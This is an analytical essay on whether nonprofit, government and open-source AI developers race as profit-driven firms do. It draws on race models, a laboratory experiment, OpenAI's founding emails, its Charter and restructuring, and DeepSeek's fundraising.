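# Do nonprofit, state-run and open-source AI developers race as profit-driven firms do?

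## What does it mean for an AI developer to race?

Companies, governments, universities and groups of volunteers all build artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best-known developers, including OpenAI (the American maker of ChatGPT) and DeepSeek (a Chinese company based in Hangzhou), compete to build the most capable ones. Many researchers worry that this competition makes developers move too fast and take too little care. People who share this worry disagree about why developers rush. Some blame competition itself, which they think would push any developer to rush, whatever its aims. Others blame profit and the capitalism that rewards it. Developers that do not work for shareholders offer a partial test, because if they race too, profit cannot be the whole cause.

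Writers often give both explanations at once, which makes them easy to confuse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, describes a collective action problem in which every company spends less on safety than it would like and none gains an advantage. It also mentions the pressure on listed companies to show investors progress every quarter, which leaves little room for safety work that takes months or years. A government laboratory could face the same collective action problem, but it has no investors to report to, so it would not be rushed by the need to show quarterly results.

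Much of the competition is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Nobody has agreed on how to tell when a model has reached AGI, so in practice developers compete over each new model. The most capable models at a given time are called the frontier. Compute means the chips and computing time used to train and run a model.

### Speed, rivalry and safety

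A race is competition in which a developer changes its speed, spending or precautions because a rival might reach the same goal first. People often confuse racing with working fast, or with cutting safety work to go faster. A team that works weekends because its members want to see a disease cured is working fast, but it isn't racing if it would do the same without rivals. If it starts working weekends because it hears that another team is close, it is racing. It may still test its models as carefully as before, perhaps by hiring more testers. It trades safety for speed only if it drops some of the testing to save time.

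A developer that never skips a test can still do harm by racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would probably shorten the time the world has to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

Some writers include a loss of safety in the definition of racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that racing involves a willingness to give up some safety for a competitive advantage. *To regulate or not* (2019), which models an AI race mathematically, allows that a developer may be able to go faster only by cutting corners, and assumes that the chance of a setback rises linearly with how often it does so. Including the loss of safety is sensible for studying the trade-off between speed and safety, but not for asking whether nonprofits and governments race. It would exclude a nonprofit that doubled its spending to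 catch a rival but tested as thoroughly as before.

A laboratory game gives a rough idea of how to tell a reaction to a rival from plain haste. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose each round between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. A player in the 60% version who chose Unsafe half the time would carry a 30% risk. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a one-in-five chance of ending at each further round.

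The data did not support either of the two researchers' predictions, that a higher ceiling would make people more careful and that a person's general taste for risk would show in their choices. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were roughly 1.8 times as high if the rival's previous move had been Unsafe (a coefficient of 0.607 in the fullest regression, on data from 338 players). Players who had fallen behind also leaned towards Unsafe, but this result is less certain because it is statistically significant only when the analysis takes first-round choices into account (p = 0.048, compared with p = 0.113 otherwise).

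Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, so a new experiment would have to confirm them. Everyone in the game also played for a payoff, so we can't infer from it what people with nothing to gain would do. Still, the game makes the definition concrete. A player who opens with Unsafe may be racing in anticipation of the rival's move, or may just like the higher pay. Switching to Unsafe right after the rival plays Unsafe is much better evidence of racing.

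### Four signs of racing

Nobody can observe what a real developer would have done without rivals, so outsiders have to rely on statements, budgets, release dates and the accounts of people who were there. This evidence can show four signs of racing. The examples below concern an invented laboratory, Larch, and its invented rival, Birch.

1. The developer names a rival to beat or catch. Larch's director tells the staff that the goal for the year is to overtake Birch.
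2. It changes its spending or timing in response to that rival. Larch has a release planned for September. Birch announces a model for July, and Larch moves its own release to June.
3. It cuts safety work to keep up. Larch's testers were going to have eight weeks with the new model. They get three, and the model goes out with a list of tests that nobody ran.
4. It goes on while saying that a slower pace would be better. The director signs an open letter calling for the whole field to slow down, orders more chips the same week, and explains that Birch would never stop.

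Some of these signs are stronger evidence than others. Moving a release or cutting tests because of a rival is racing, by definition. Naming a rival is weaker evidence because leaders have other reasons to do it. It helps them raise money from investors, and probably helps even more when they ask ministers for it. Such talk becomes useful when a date or a budget changes soon afterwards, because it suggests a reason for the change. The director's regret helps distinguish a developer that feels trapped in a race from one that enjoys it. But regret is also a convenient excuse, so the developer's actions are better evidence.

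Cuts to safety work are the hardest sign to establish, because they have to be measured against a baseline. A laboratory that never planned any tests has none to cut, so it would wrongly look better than Larch on this sign. The absence of cuts therefore means little unless we know how much safety work there was to begin with.

DeepSeek's fundraising shows how hard it can be to tell whether a developer is racing. *China’s AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that the company raised about $15 billion in October 2026 as part of an effort to keep up with Western frontier firms. This appears to show both a named rival and a change in spending, but the wording is the reporter's. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that May that the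 company wanted only to do whatever would make its models more intelligent. That account of his remarks mentions no rival. *消息称DeepSeek已完成其首轮外部融资，筹集超500亿元* (杨, 2026), which covers the company's earlier fundraising, attributes the need for capital to the rising cost of compute and to growing competition for AI talent, which involves rivals even if DeepSeek never mentions them.

### Who keeps the surplus, who pays and who can stop the work

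"Non-commercial" AI developers can include a charity that the law forbids to pay owners, a private company whose founder doesn't care about profit, a government laboratory, or a few hundred volunteers on a chat server. There is no reason to expect all of these to behave alike. They are better sorted by who may keep any surplus, who pays for the compute, and who can order the work to stop. The first bears most directly on the profit motive, the aim of earning returns that owners or investors can keep. The second matters because whoever pays can ask for quick results.

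| Developer | Who may keep the surplus | Who pays for the compute | Who can order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in 2016 | Nobody; it stays in the nonprofit | Donors | The nonprofit's board |
| OpenAI now (late 2026) | Shareholders, one of which is a nonprofit foundation | Investors and customers | The company's board, and the foundation that appoints it |
| DeepSeek (November 2026) | Its founder and outside investors | The founder, his hedge fund and outside investors | The founder |
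| A government institute | The state | Taxpayers | The minister or agency in charge |
| A volunteer collective | Usually nobody, since there is rarely a surplus | Donors of money or computing time | Nobody for the whole group, though a donor can withdraw the chips |
| A listed company | Shareholders | Investors, lenders and customers | Its board and managers |

(Regulators come on top of this in every row, wherever the law gives them the power.)

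OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015, when Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion (Murray and Andhov, *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, 2026). Unlike a company, it was bound by the non-distribution constraint, the legal rule that a nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to owners. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann based his theory of nonprofits on this rule in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), which *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* still counts as the leading economic account of why they exist. He argued that nonprofits address contract failure, which occurs when the people who pay for a service cannot check what they are getting, as when a donor pays for food aid in a distant country. They have more reason to trust an organisation whose managers cannot pocket what they save by doing the job badly.

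The constraint still allows a nonprofit to pay good salaries, grow as large as it likes, and try to beat everyone else in its field. A nonprofit can also own a company that has investors. OpenAI created such a subsidiary in 2019, and Murray and Andhov report that its investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit.

Since October 2025, OpenAI's subsidiary has been a public benefit corporation, a company with shareholders that must also pursue a stated public purpose. This form doesn't cap what shareholders can earn. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the company when the change took effect, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the rest. OpenAI is still not publicly traded. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as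 Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on December 1 that OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion more from private investors.

The Foundation appoints the company's directors through a special class of stock, and would keep that right even if it sold its whole 26% stake (Bracy and Aguilar, 2026). On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This rule appears in the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, and not every public benefit corporation has it. The Foundation's safety committee can also stop the release of a product, according to a statement by Delaware's attorney general reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). In the same article, the critic Robert Weissman calls the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the company.

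The OpenAI Foundation had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025. By the end of that year, its shares and rights to shares in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion, according to a tax filing that the New York Times obtained and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) excerpted. The non-distribution constraint keeps any owner from taking that money, but a charity whose wealth consists almost entirely of one company's shares still has a strong interest in how that company does.

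DeepSeek was never a nonprofit. Until 2026 all its money came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang also founded, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (2026). So if DeepSeek was non-commercial in those years, it was only in Liang's intentions, which he could change without asking anyone. OpenAI's restructuring, by contrast, took nearly a year of talks with two attorneys general. DeepSeek now has many outside shareholders. Those who joined in its second round hold 17.3% through a single vehicle, and they include the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). Liang kept tight control of the first round, at least. By 杨's account, most investors got no votes and cannot sell for five years, and the one exception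 was a national AI fund, which got a vote.

### Why money matters to every developer

Training a frontier model means repeatedly adjusting billions or even trillions of numbers as the model processes a huge amount of text and other data. This takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, running for weeks or months, as well as electricity, buildings and some of the best-paid engineers in the world. Developers have found with each generation that more compute tends to produce a more capable model, so the price of staying at the frontier keeps rising.

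A developer can therefore need investors even if it didn't set out to make a profit. Murray and Andhov say Altman sought more cash in 2019 because training was expensive. This makes the table harder to use than it looks, because who pays for the compute can change who may keep the surplus.

The label "open-weight" also causes confusion, because it describes how a developer releases a model, not who owns the developer. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights). DeepSeek has released its best-known models this way, and investors now value it at about $92 billion. OpenAI was still under its nonprofit's control in 2019 when it held back the full version of GPT-2, one of its early language models, and released it in stages.

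## What should happen when shareholders are taken away?

Suppose a court cancelled every share in every AI company but left the staff, chips and rivals in place. People who blame competition for the rush would expect little to change, because each laboratory could still lose to another. Those who blame owners' greed would expect a slowdown. But some critics of capitalism would also expect little slowdown, because the laboratories would still have to raise money and sell things in a market.

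### The multipolar trap

A multipolar trap is a situation in which several parties each do what competition rewards and all end up worse off, regardless of their motives. The blogger Scott Alexander collected examples in his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). In one, a clothing manufacturer would like to pay its workers more, but higher wages would mean higher prices, customers would go to a cheaper rival, and the manufacturer would go bankrupt. Its rivals may all want to raise wages too, but none can afford to do so first.

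Other examples have nothing to do with profit. Countries buy weapons because their neighbours do, although all of them would be better off if nobody had an army. Alexander puts the cost at 5% to 30% of a large country's budget. He also imagines rats on a crowded island, some of which spend part of their time on art. These rats find less food than those that only forage, so fewer of their young survive, and after some generations no rat makes art. Readers of Ginsberg often take Moloch to stand for capitalism. Alexander thinks this is a big part of the answer but doesn't quite fit, and he lists capitalism as one of fourteen examples.

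The manufacturer sees the danger and gives in, whereas the artistic rats never decide anything and die out. Both could happen in AI. A laboratory might cut its testing because it sees a rival gaining. Or it might refuse, fall behind, and lose its best researchers and then its donors, leaving the frontier to laboratories that did cut their testing. Either could happen to a laboratory without shareholders, so anyone who believes in the trap should expect a nonprofit to race or lose its influence.

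A trap this strict requires very selfish parties and very tight competition. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander’s Moloch*, a reply to the essay, objects that Alexander seems to assume 100% selfishness, and argues that niceness would have a much better chance of winning at 95%. Competition is also often looser than in the examples. A manufacturer with a patent or loyal customers can pay good wages for years. So whether competition traps AI developers should depend on how much they mind losing and how close their nearest rival is.

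### A race between two teams

A small mathematical model includes both of these things. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. It works like this:

1. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution).
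3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score finishes first and wins.
4. The winner's AI turns out safe with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. At a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.
5. A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe win at 1 minus its enmity.

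Enmity is how much worse a team thinks a rival's safe win would be than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose now that the invented laboratories Larch and Birch know each other's capability. Larch is ahead by 0.2, both have an enmity of 0.4, and Larch starts with a safety level of 0.7. Birch can make up the gap and win by setting its own safety level just below 0.5. Winning that way is worth almost 0.5 to Birch, while letting Larch win is worth only 0.7 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.42. So Birch cuts its precautions, and Larch has to cut its own to stay in front.

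The cutting stops when Larch reaches 0.5. Birch would then have to go below 0.3 to overtake Larch, and letting Larch win is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to Birch, so Birch gains nothing by cutting further.

The same reasoning works for any numbers. If the leader's safety level is *s*, its lead is Δ and enmity is *e*, the follower is indifferent when

*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = Δ/*e*.

The leader's safety is therefore its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1, which means taking every precaution. The last column below comes from Armstrong and colleagues' formula for overall risk, which averages over all the leads that could arise by chance if both capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

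| Enmity | Leader's safety with a lead of 0.2 | Chance of disaster with that lead | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 67% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 19% |

The model is useful for working out which changes make a race worse, but its percentages are not estimates of real danger. It assumes a single prize and a single moment of victory, while real developers release a new AI system every few months and can learn from each other's accidents.

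If we treat Nintil's 5% of kindness as a drop in enmity from 1 to 0.95, it raises the safety of a leader with a lead of 0.2 only from 0.20 to 0.21. A larger lead would help much more. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

Extra teams usually add to the danger. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With capabilities between 0 and 1 and maximum enmity, two teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5, three would choose 0.33 and five would choose 0.2. A nonprofit laboratory founded to make AI safer is also one more competitor, so it would have to reduce enmity enough to offset the danger it adds.

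Knowing where the teams stand also raises the risk in this example. Two teams that know neither their own position nor their rival's face a 50% chance of disaster, compared with an average of 67% for two that know both exactly. A leader that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to take risks.

### Where profit could enter the model

The model has no variable for profit, and the word "profitable" appears only once in the paper, in a description of a successful project. But profit could still have an effect by raising enmity. If investors make a fortune when their company wins and lose their stake when a rival does, it will be little comfort to them that the rival's AI is safe.

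A charity whose only goal is for the world to have safe AI should have an enmity close to 0, because a rival's safe AI would meet that goal just as well. But if the charity thinks the rival would use powerful AI to seize control of a country, it might consider the rival's success no better than a disaster.

National rivalry and pride can also push developers to race. In *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee in 2023 that "we want America to lead", and acknowledged that slowing down might let China or someone else make faster progress. Lovely also quotes the AI researcher Richard Sutton, who wrote that creating digital superintelligence would be the greatest intellectual achievement of all time. Anyone who wants the credit for that has a reason to get there first, even if they own no shares.

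Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Companies could in principle do all of this and remain profitable.

In this model, if enmity were 0, every team would take every precaution, however many teams there were and however close they were. Competition therefore causes a race only if the teams also mind losing. This qualifies the idea that a multipolar trap works whatever people want. It also means the disagreement about profit is partly about how much of the enmity between AI developers comes from money.

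The result also depends on which team has the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the two-team calculation also works when the teams differ. Suppose Larch is a nonprofit with an enmity of 0 and a lead of 0.2, and Birch is a company with an enmity of 1. Birch will keep undercutting Larch on safety until Larch is down to a safety level of 0.2. Larch follows because at each step it can win with more precautions than Birch would take. Birch's enmity sets the result, so Larch's good intentions make no difference. If the nonprofit were the follower, the company in front could take every precaution without fear of losing.

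If Larch could commit in advance, it would do better to keep every precaution and let Birch win with a safety level of almost 0.8, which is much safer than winning at 0.2. But Larch would have to be willing to lose and to trust Birch to maintain that safety level.

### Two ways to blame capitalism

In the anti-capitalist account, dangerous AI races come from capitalism. The owner-motive version of this account attributes them to owners' desire for profit. The market-pressure version attributes them to the pressure markets put on everyone, including people who don't care about profit. Lovely's essay, a cover story for the American socialist magazine Jacobin, contains both versions.

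In the owner-motive version, a company's owners keep what it earns from AI, while the public bears most of the harm if something goes badly wrong, so the owners will accept risks that the public would refuse. Lovely writes that profit-maximising actors will keep imposing risks that nobody else agreed to bear. He sees AGI as an especially large prize for employers because it could do the work of employees without wages or breaks. His later book, *Obsolete*, treats the replacement of workers as a problem of political economy, according to Jacobin's September 2026 review, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* He argues there that a tiny group of people with very rich backers is trying to make everyone else obsolete.

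Altman said in 2021 that OpenAI's founders had been similarly nervous about the incentive for unlimited profit, and that with very powerful AI "you do not want an incentive to maximize profit indefinitely".

If AI developers race mainly because their owners want profit, a developer without owners should have much less reason to race. Its staff might still race for fame, and Lovely allows for this when he says people may build superintelligence for riches or "simply the glory". But if a nonprofit raced as hard as a listed company, that would be strong evidence that owners' desire for profit is not the main cause.

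Companies have both owners and rivals, so they are poor evidence about which of the two causes racing. Google declared a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, then rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, over the opposition of employees who called it "a pathological liar" in internal discussions. This fits the owner-motive version, because Google's shareholders had a very profitable search business to protect. It fits the multipolar trap just as well, because Google was reacting to a rival.

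The market-pressure version goes back to Karl Marx, who wrote in *Capital* (1867) about the coercive laws of competition. He argued that factory owners' treatment of their workers did not depend on whether the owners were good or bad people. An owner who spent more on workers would lose business to rivals who spent less. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, gave much the same explanation for why AI developers cut corners. He said that intentions hardly matter under such intense competitive pressure. He didn't limit the point to capitalism, and someone who blames the multipolar trap could also make it.

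For AI developers, much of the pressure comes through fundraising. A developer at a leading laboratory told Lovely that its leaders seek profit mostly to raise money, because they expect AI to make money unnecessary. Once they have the money, the investors push for profit anyway.

Lovely notes that the three leading laboratories of the time, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all began as independent organisations with a mission. By the time he wrote, DeepMind belonged to Google and the other two had taken billions from large technology companies. DeepMind's founders tried to break away in 2017, but stayed after Google responded with higher salaries and more stock for them and their staff. This shows the pull of personal gain at least as clearly as it shows market pressure.

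A nonprofit in a capitalist economy has no owners, but it needs investors once compute costs more than its donors will give. Investors prefer a developer that looks likely to win, so the market-pressure version predicts that such a nonprofit will race. OpenAI's conduct as a nonprofit can count against the owner-motive version, but it can't refute the market-pressure version.

Gulf Times' *In AI, capital wins again* applies similar reasoning to the nonprofit board that fired Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. It concludes that the board deserves credit for trying, but that ethical rules, governance structures and principled board members are not enough to keep people safe. Some of the people who brought Altman back still stood to profit, since employees had shares to sell and Microsoft had billions invested. The owner-motive version therefore does not necessarily predict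 that the board would win, even though its members had no shares to protect.

The market-pressure version can be tested only if it exempts some developers. The obvious candidate is a developer that is funded by taxes or gifts, sells nothing and needs no investors. But the theory could be stretched to cover governments too. According to the same essay, few governments dare to reassert control over their financial systems, for fear that capital will leave the country. If that fear also drives a government's AI laboratory, then every developer today is under market pressure, and no existing developer could count as evidence against the theory.

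### Would a country without capitalists race?

The market-pressure version and the multipolar trap give almost the same account of what happens inside a market, where Marx's factory owner and Alexander's clothing manufacturer are in the same position. The two explanations differ on what would happen if the market were gone.

Critics of the anti-capitalist account reply that the incentives to build AI would remain, because governments want security, prestige and economic growth under any economic system. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, yet it built nuclear and biological weapons to keep up with its rivals. It was also careless with dangerous technology. Anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed dozens of people, and a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986.

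The weapons are good evidence that states can race without a profit motive. Chernobyl is much weaker evidence, because a country can run a power station carelessly without racing anyone. But we should most expect states to race over weapons, since losing could mean invasion. A socialist government that felt no military threat from AI might develop it slowly or not at all.

A defender of the anti-capitalist account can argue that capitalism gives people an unusually direct reason to hurry. Someone who buys a warehouse full of chips keeps the income from them. An official who persuaded a government to spend a fifth of the national income on chips would gain little personally, and would have to answer to everyone who wanted hospitals instead. Governments also worry that mass unemployment could cause unrest. So ending capitalism could weaken the incentives to race and slow the race without eliminating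 either.

Schneier on Security's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) calls for adequate taxes on profits, strong antitrust enforcement, and a corporate duty to more people than the majority shareholders. These reforms are meant to spread the benefits of AI, and explicitly not to slow its progress. The essay cites China's success with government-endorsed open-weight models as a sign that any pledge to scale back deployment would be futile. This is a trap argument, in which restraint fails because others carry on. But China's example is weak evidence of how developers behave without shareholders, because a government can endorse a model that a company built for profit.

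Some writers on the left also doubt that changing the economic system would be enough. The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* considers a detailed plan for a democratic economy after capitalism and argues that AI would create problems in it that no amount of democratic procedure could fix. It faults socialists for treating technology as a neutral tool that the wrong class happens to control. If technology is not neutral, some of AI's dangers might remain under public ownership even if nobody were racing to develop it.

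### What each account predicts

The accounts disagree about when developers race as well as which ones do. If owners' desire for profit is the cause, a developer should start racing, or race harder, when investors arrive. If the cause is market pressure, the change should come earlier, when the developer's plans outgrow what its donors or founder can pay for. If the cause is a multipolar trap, the change should come when a rival gets close, because in the model the leader's safety falls as its lead shrinks. OpenAI took on investors in 2019 and DeepSeek did so in 2026, so we can compare how each behaved before and after.

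The table assumes that each developer has a capable rival nearby and would mind losing to it. It leaves out listed companies because all the accounts predict that they will race.

| Developer | Multipolar trap | Owner-motive version | Market-pressure version | Where the accounts truly differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nonprofit that has to raise money from investors or very rich donors | Races | Races little or not at all | Races | Only the owner-motive version is at risk. The other two make the same prediction. |
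| A private company whose owner pays for everything and doesn't want profit | Races | Races little or not at all | Races little until it needs outside money or customers | The trap differs from both anti-capitalist versions, but only while the owner's money lasts. |
| A government laboratory that lives on taxes and sells nothing | Races, especially against a rival state | Races little or not at all | Races little, unless the government fears losing trade or investment | **This is the clearest difference** between the trap and both anti-capitalist versions. |
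| Volunteers or academics with donated compute and nothing to sell | Race for credit or influence, or drop out of the frontier | Race little or not at all | Race little, unless they want jobs or funding from industry | The trap differs from both anti-capitalist versions if the group is close enough to a rival to have a chance of winning. |

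## Did OpenAI race when it was only a nonprofit?

OpenAI had no shareholders from its launch in December 2015 until March 2019, so the owner-motive version of the anti-capitalist account predicts that it raced little or not at all then. Outsiders know a good deal about the founders' thinking from their private emails. Lawyers filed many of these in court after Elon Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018, sued OpenAI in 2024, and OpenAI published more in its defence. Each side picked emails that helped its case, and some passages are still blacked out.

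### A Manhattan Project to beat Google

Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk on 25 May 2015. In this email, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from the court record, he reasoned in three steps:

1. It is almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI.
2. If AI is coming anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first".
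3. So perhaps Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", a reference to the American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

The second step doesn't follow from the first, because governments might be able to slow AI down even if nobody can stop it. Altman didn't consider this, although he did promise to support all regulation "aggressively". He also gave no reason to think a new project would be safer than Google's. A month later he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement", but the mission was still to create the first general AI.

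Musk had a reason unrelated to money for wanting Google to lose. Google owned DeepMind, the London laboratory led by Demis Hassabis, and in February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In the race model, this counts as high enmity.

In November 2015 Greg Brockman, another founder, told Musk that he wanted OpenAI to be a neutral group that would turn the conversation towards humanity winning, whichever organisation succeeded. Musk liked the draft announcement but thought the planned $100 million funding figure would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He told Brockman to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't.

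### Bidding for researchers

Altman's first email also proposed giving the staff "startup-like compensation if it works", though the technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. He later proposed paying them partly in Y Combinator stock, whose value would not depend on what they built. He thought this would remove some of the conflict between their pay and the mission. Musk wrote that the stock muddied people's incentives. He suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it.

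On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join. He asked to raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Brockman later reported that OpenAI had raised every founding salary from $175,000 to $275,000 the day after the launch, and had asked the staff to promise to ignore all counteroffers.

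OpenAI still paid much less than its rivals. In early 2016 it was trying to hire Ian Goodfellow, who earned $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year at Google. Brockman asked Musk whether to keep salaries mostly flat. Musk told him to go higher, because without the best people "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

Musk and Altman raised pay because of what a rival was doing, though they had no shareholders to please. They wanted these researchers in order to build general AI before DeepMind did. That differs from the ordinary competition for staff that any employer may face. A university that matches a competing offer for a chemist isn't in a dangerous race.

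### Paying for compute

The cost of chips became a problem in 2017, while OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research head, told Musk in June that the smallest useful cluster of chips was now 10 to 100 times as large as before. In July he asked to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips most used for training AI, to 5,000 as soon as possible. In the email, which OpenAI (2024) published, he estimated that the chips would cost up to $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million to run them for a year. He expected spending to rise exponentially after that, and thought AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware in total.

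Donors could have paid for the coming year's work, but they could not fund OpenAI's plan to reach AGI. As a nonprofit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts Musk's share at $38 million. The total is about a seventh of the $1 billion that OpenAI had announced, but several times the roughly $18 million that Sutskever wanted for the coming year.

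In July 2017, Musk told Brockman that a nonprofit had been the right structure at the start but might no longer be, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Eight days later, Musk forwarded a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and called it perhaps another reason to change course. Brockman replied with a three-stage plan for reaching AGI. OpenAI would remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit that also made hardware in 2018, and turn into a government project at a later date he marked with question marks.

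The talks failed over control. Musk wanted to be chief executive, hold more than half of the shares, and have "initial control of the company", although he said his control would shrink quickly. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis might create one, and said it was therefore a bad idea to set up a structure that would let Musk do the same. Musk answered within minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

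OpenAI still had several ways to raise money. It considered selling a digital token, but dropped the idea in early 2018 after its safety staff raised concerns and Musk refused to support it. On 31 January, Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". That day Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, Musk's car company, told him that DeepMind's operating expenses had been about $250 million in 2016, not counting compute. Karpathy guessed that they had since reached half a billion a year. He suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla as its "cash cow". He also warned that a for-profit OpenAI would have to build a product, which would take attention away from research, and that its investors might push it in the wrong direction.

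By OpenAI's account, the Tesla plan would have given it a billion-dollar budget straight away, but its staff didn't want to work at Tesla. Musk left in February. That December he put the chance of OpenAI mattering next to DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%" unless it changed dramatically, and wrote that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

OpenAI created its capped-profit subsidiary in March 2019. In the draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk, OpenAI explained that it expected to need many billions of dollars and had been unable to raise that much as a nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. OpenAI said at the time that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs but "would mean changing our focus", so it would license some of its technology instead (quoted in Willison, 2026). It released ChatGPT three years later.

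### A promise to stop competing

OpenAI made its best-known promise of restraint in April 2018, when it was still only a nonprofit. In its Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would be worked out case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

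Few organisations promise, as OpenAI did, to give up their main goal if somebody else is about to achieve it, and a listed company would find such a promise hard to explain to shareholders. If OpenAI kept the promise, its enmity towards a careful rival would be close to zero.

But OpenAI would decide for itself which rivals were careful enough for the promise to apply. In 2018 the project most likely to be close to AGI was DeepMind, and OpenAI's founders had spent two years telling each other that DeepMind could not be trusted with it. So the promise might not have covered DeepMind. It also required nothing of OpenAI at the time, because nobody was within two years of AGI. In the same Charter, OpenAI committed to staying at "the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because it thought policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough.

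The promise is still in writing, because when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the California Attorney General that the new company would publish the Charter as the principles it would use to carry out its mission. According to Delaware News (2025), Delaware's attorney general also agreed not to object on the condition that the company use the Charter's principles. In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), critics of the restructuring welcomed this but pointed out that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't.

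Altman (2026) left the promise out of *Our principles*, a new list published that April. Euronews (2026) reported this as the end of OpenAI's willingness to step aside. That overstates the evidence, since the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August. Altman also wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That is weaker than agreeing to stop competing. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stood by the original promise and to describe how it had prepared to keep it. On 30 November, in OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that from a commercial perspective "competition drives progress" and helps prevent a concentration of power.

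### Holding back GPT-2

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, with a larger version each time, because it was unsure how people would use a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. Altman now calls that concern "a misplaced worry", but says OpenAI learned from it to release its models step by step so that society has time to adjust.

Delaying GPT-2's release was real restraint, and OpenAI accepted ridicule and some loss of goodwill among researchers who expected it to be open. The delay is weaker evidence about racing, because a developer can keep its models from the public and still try to reach AGI before anyone else. OpenAI didn't delay training its next model. It also had no product that depended on GPT-2, so waiting cost it little money.

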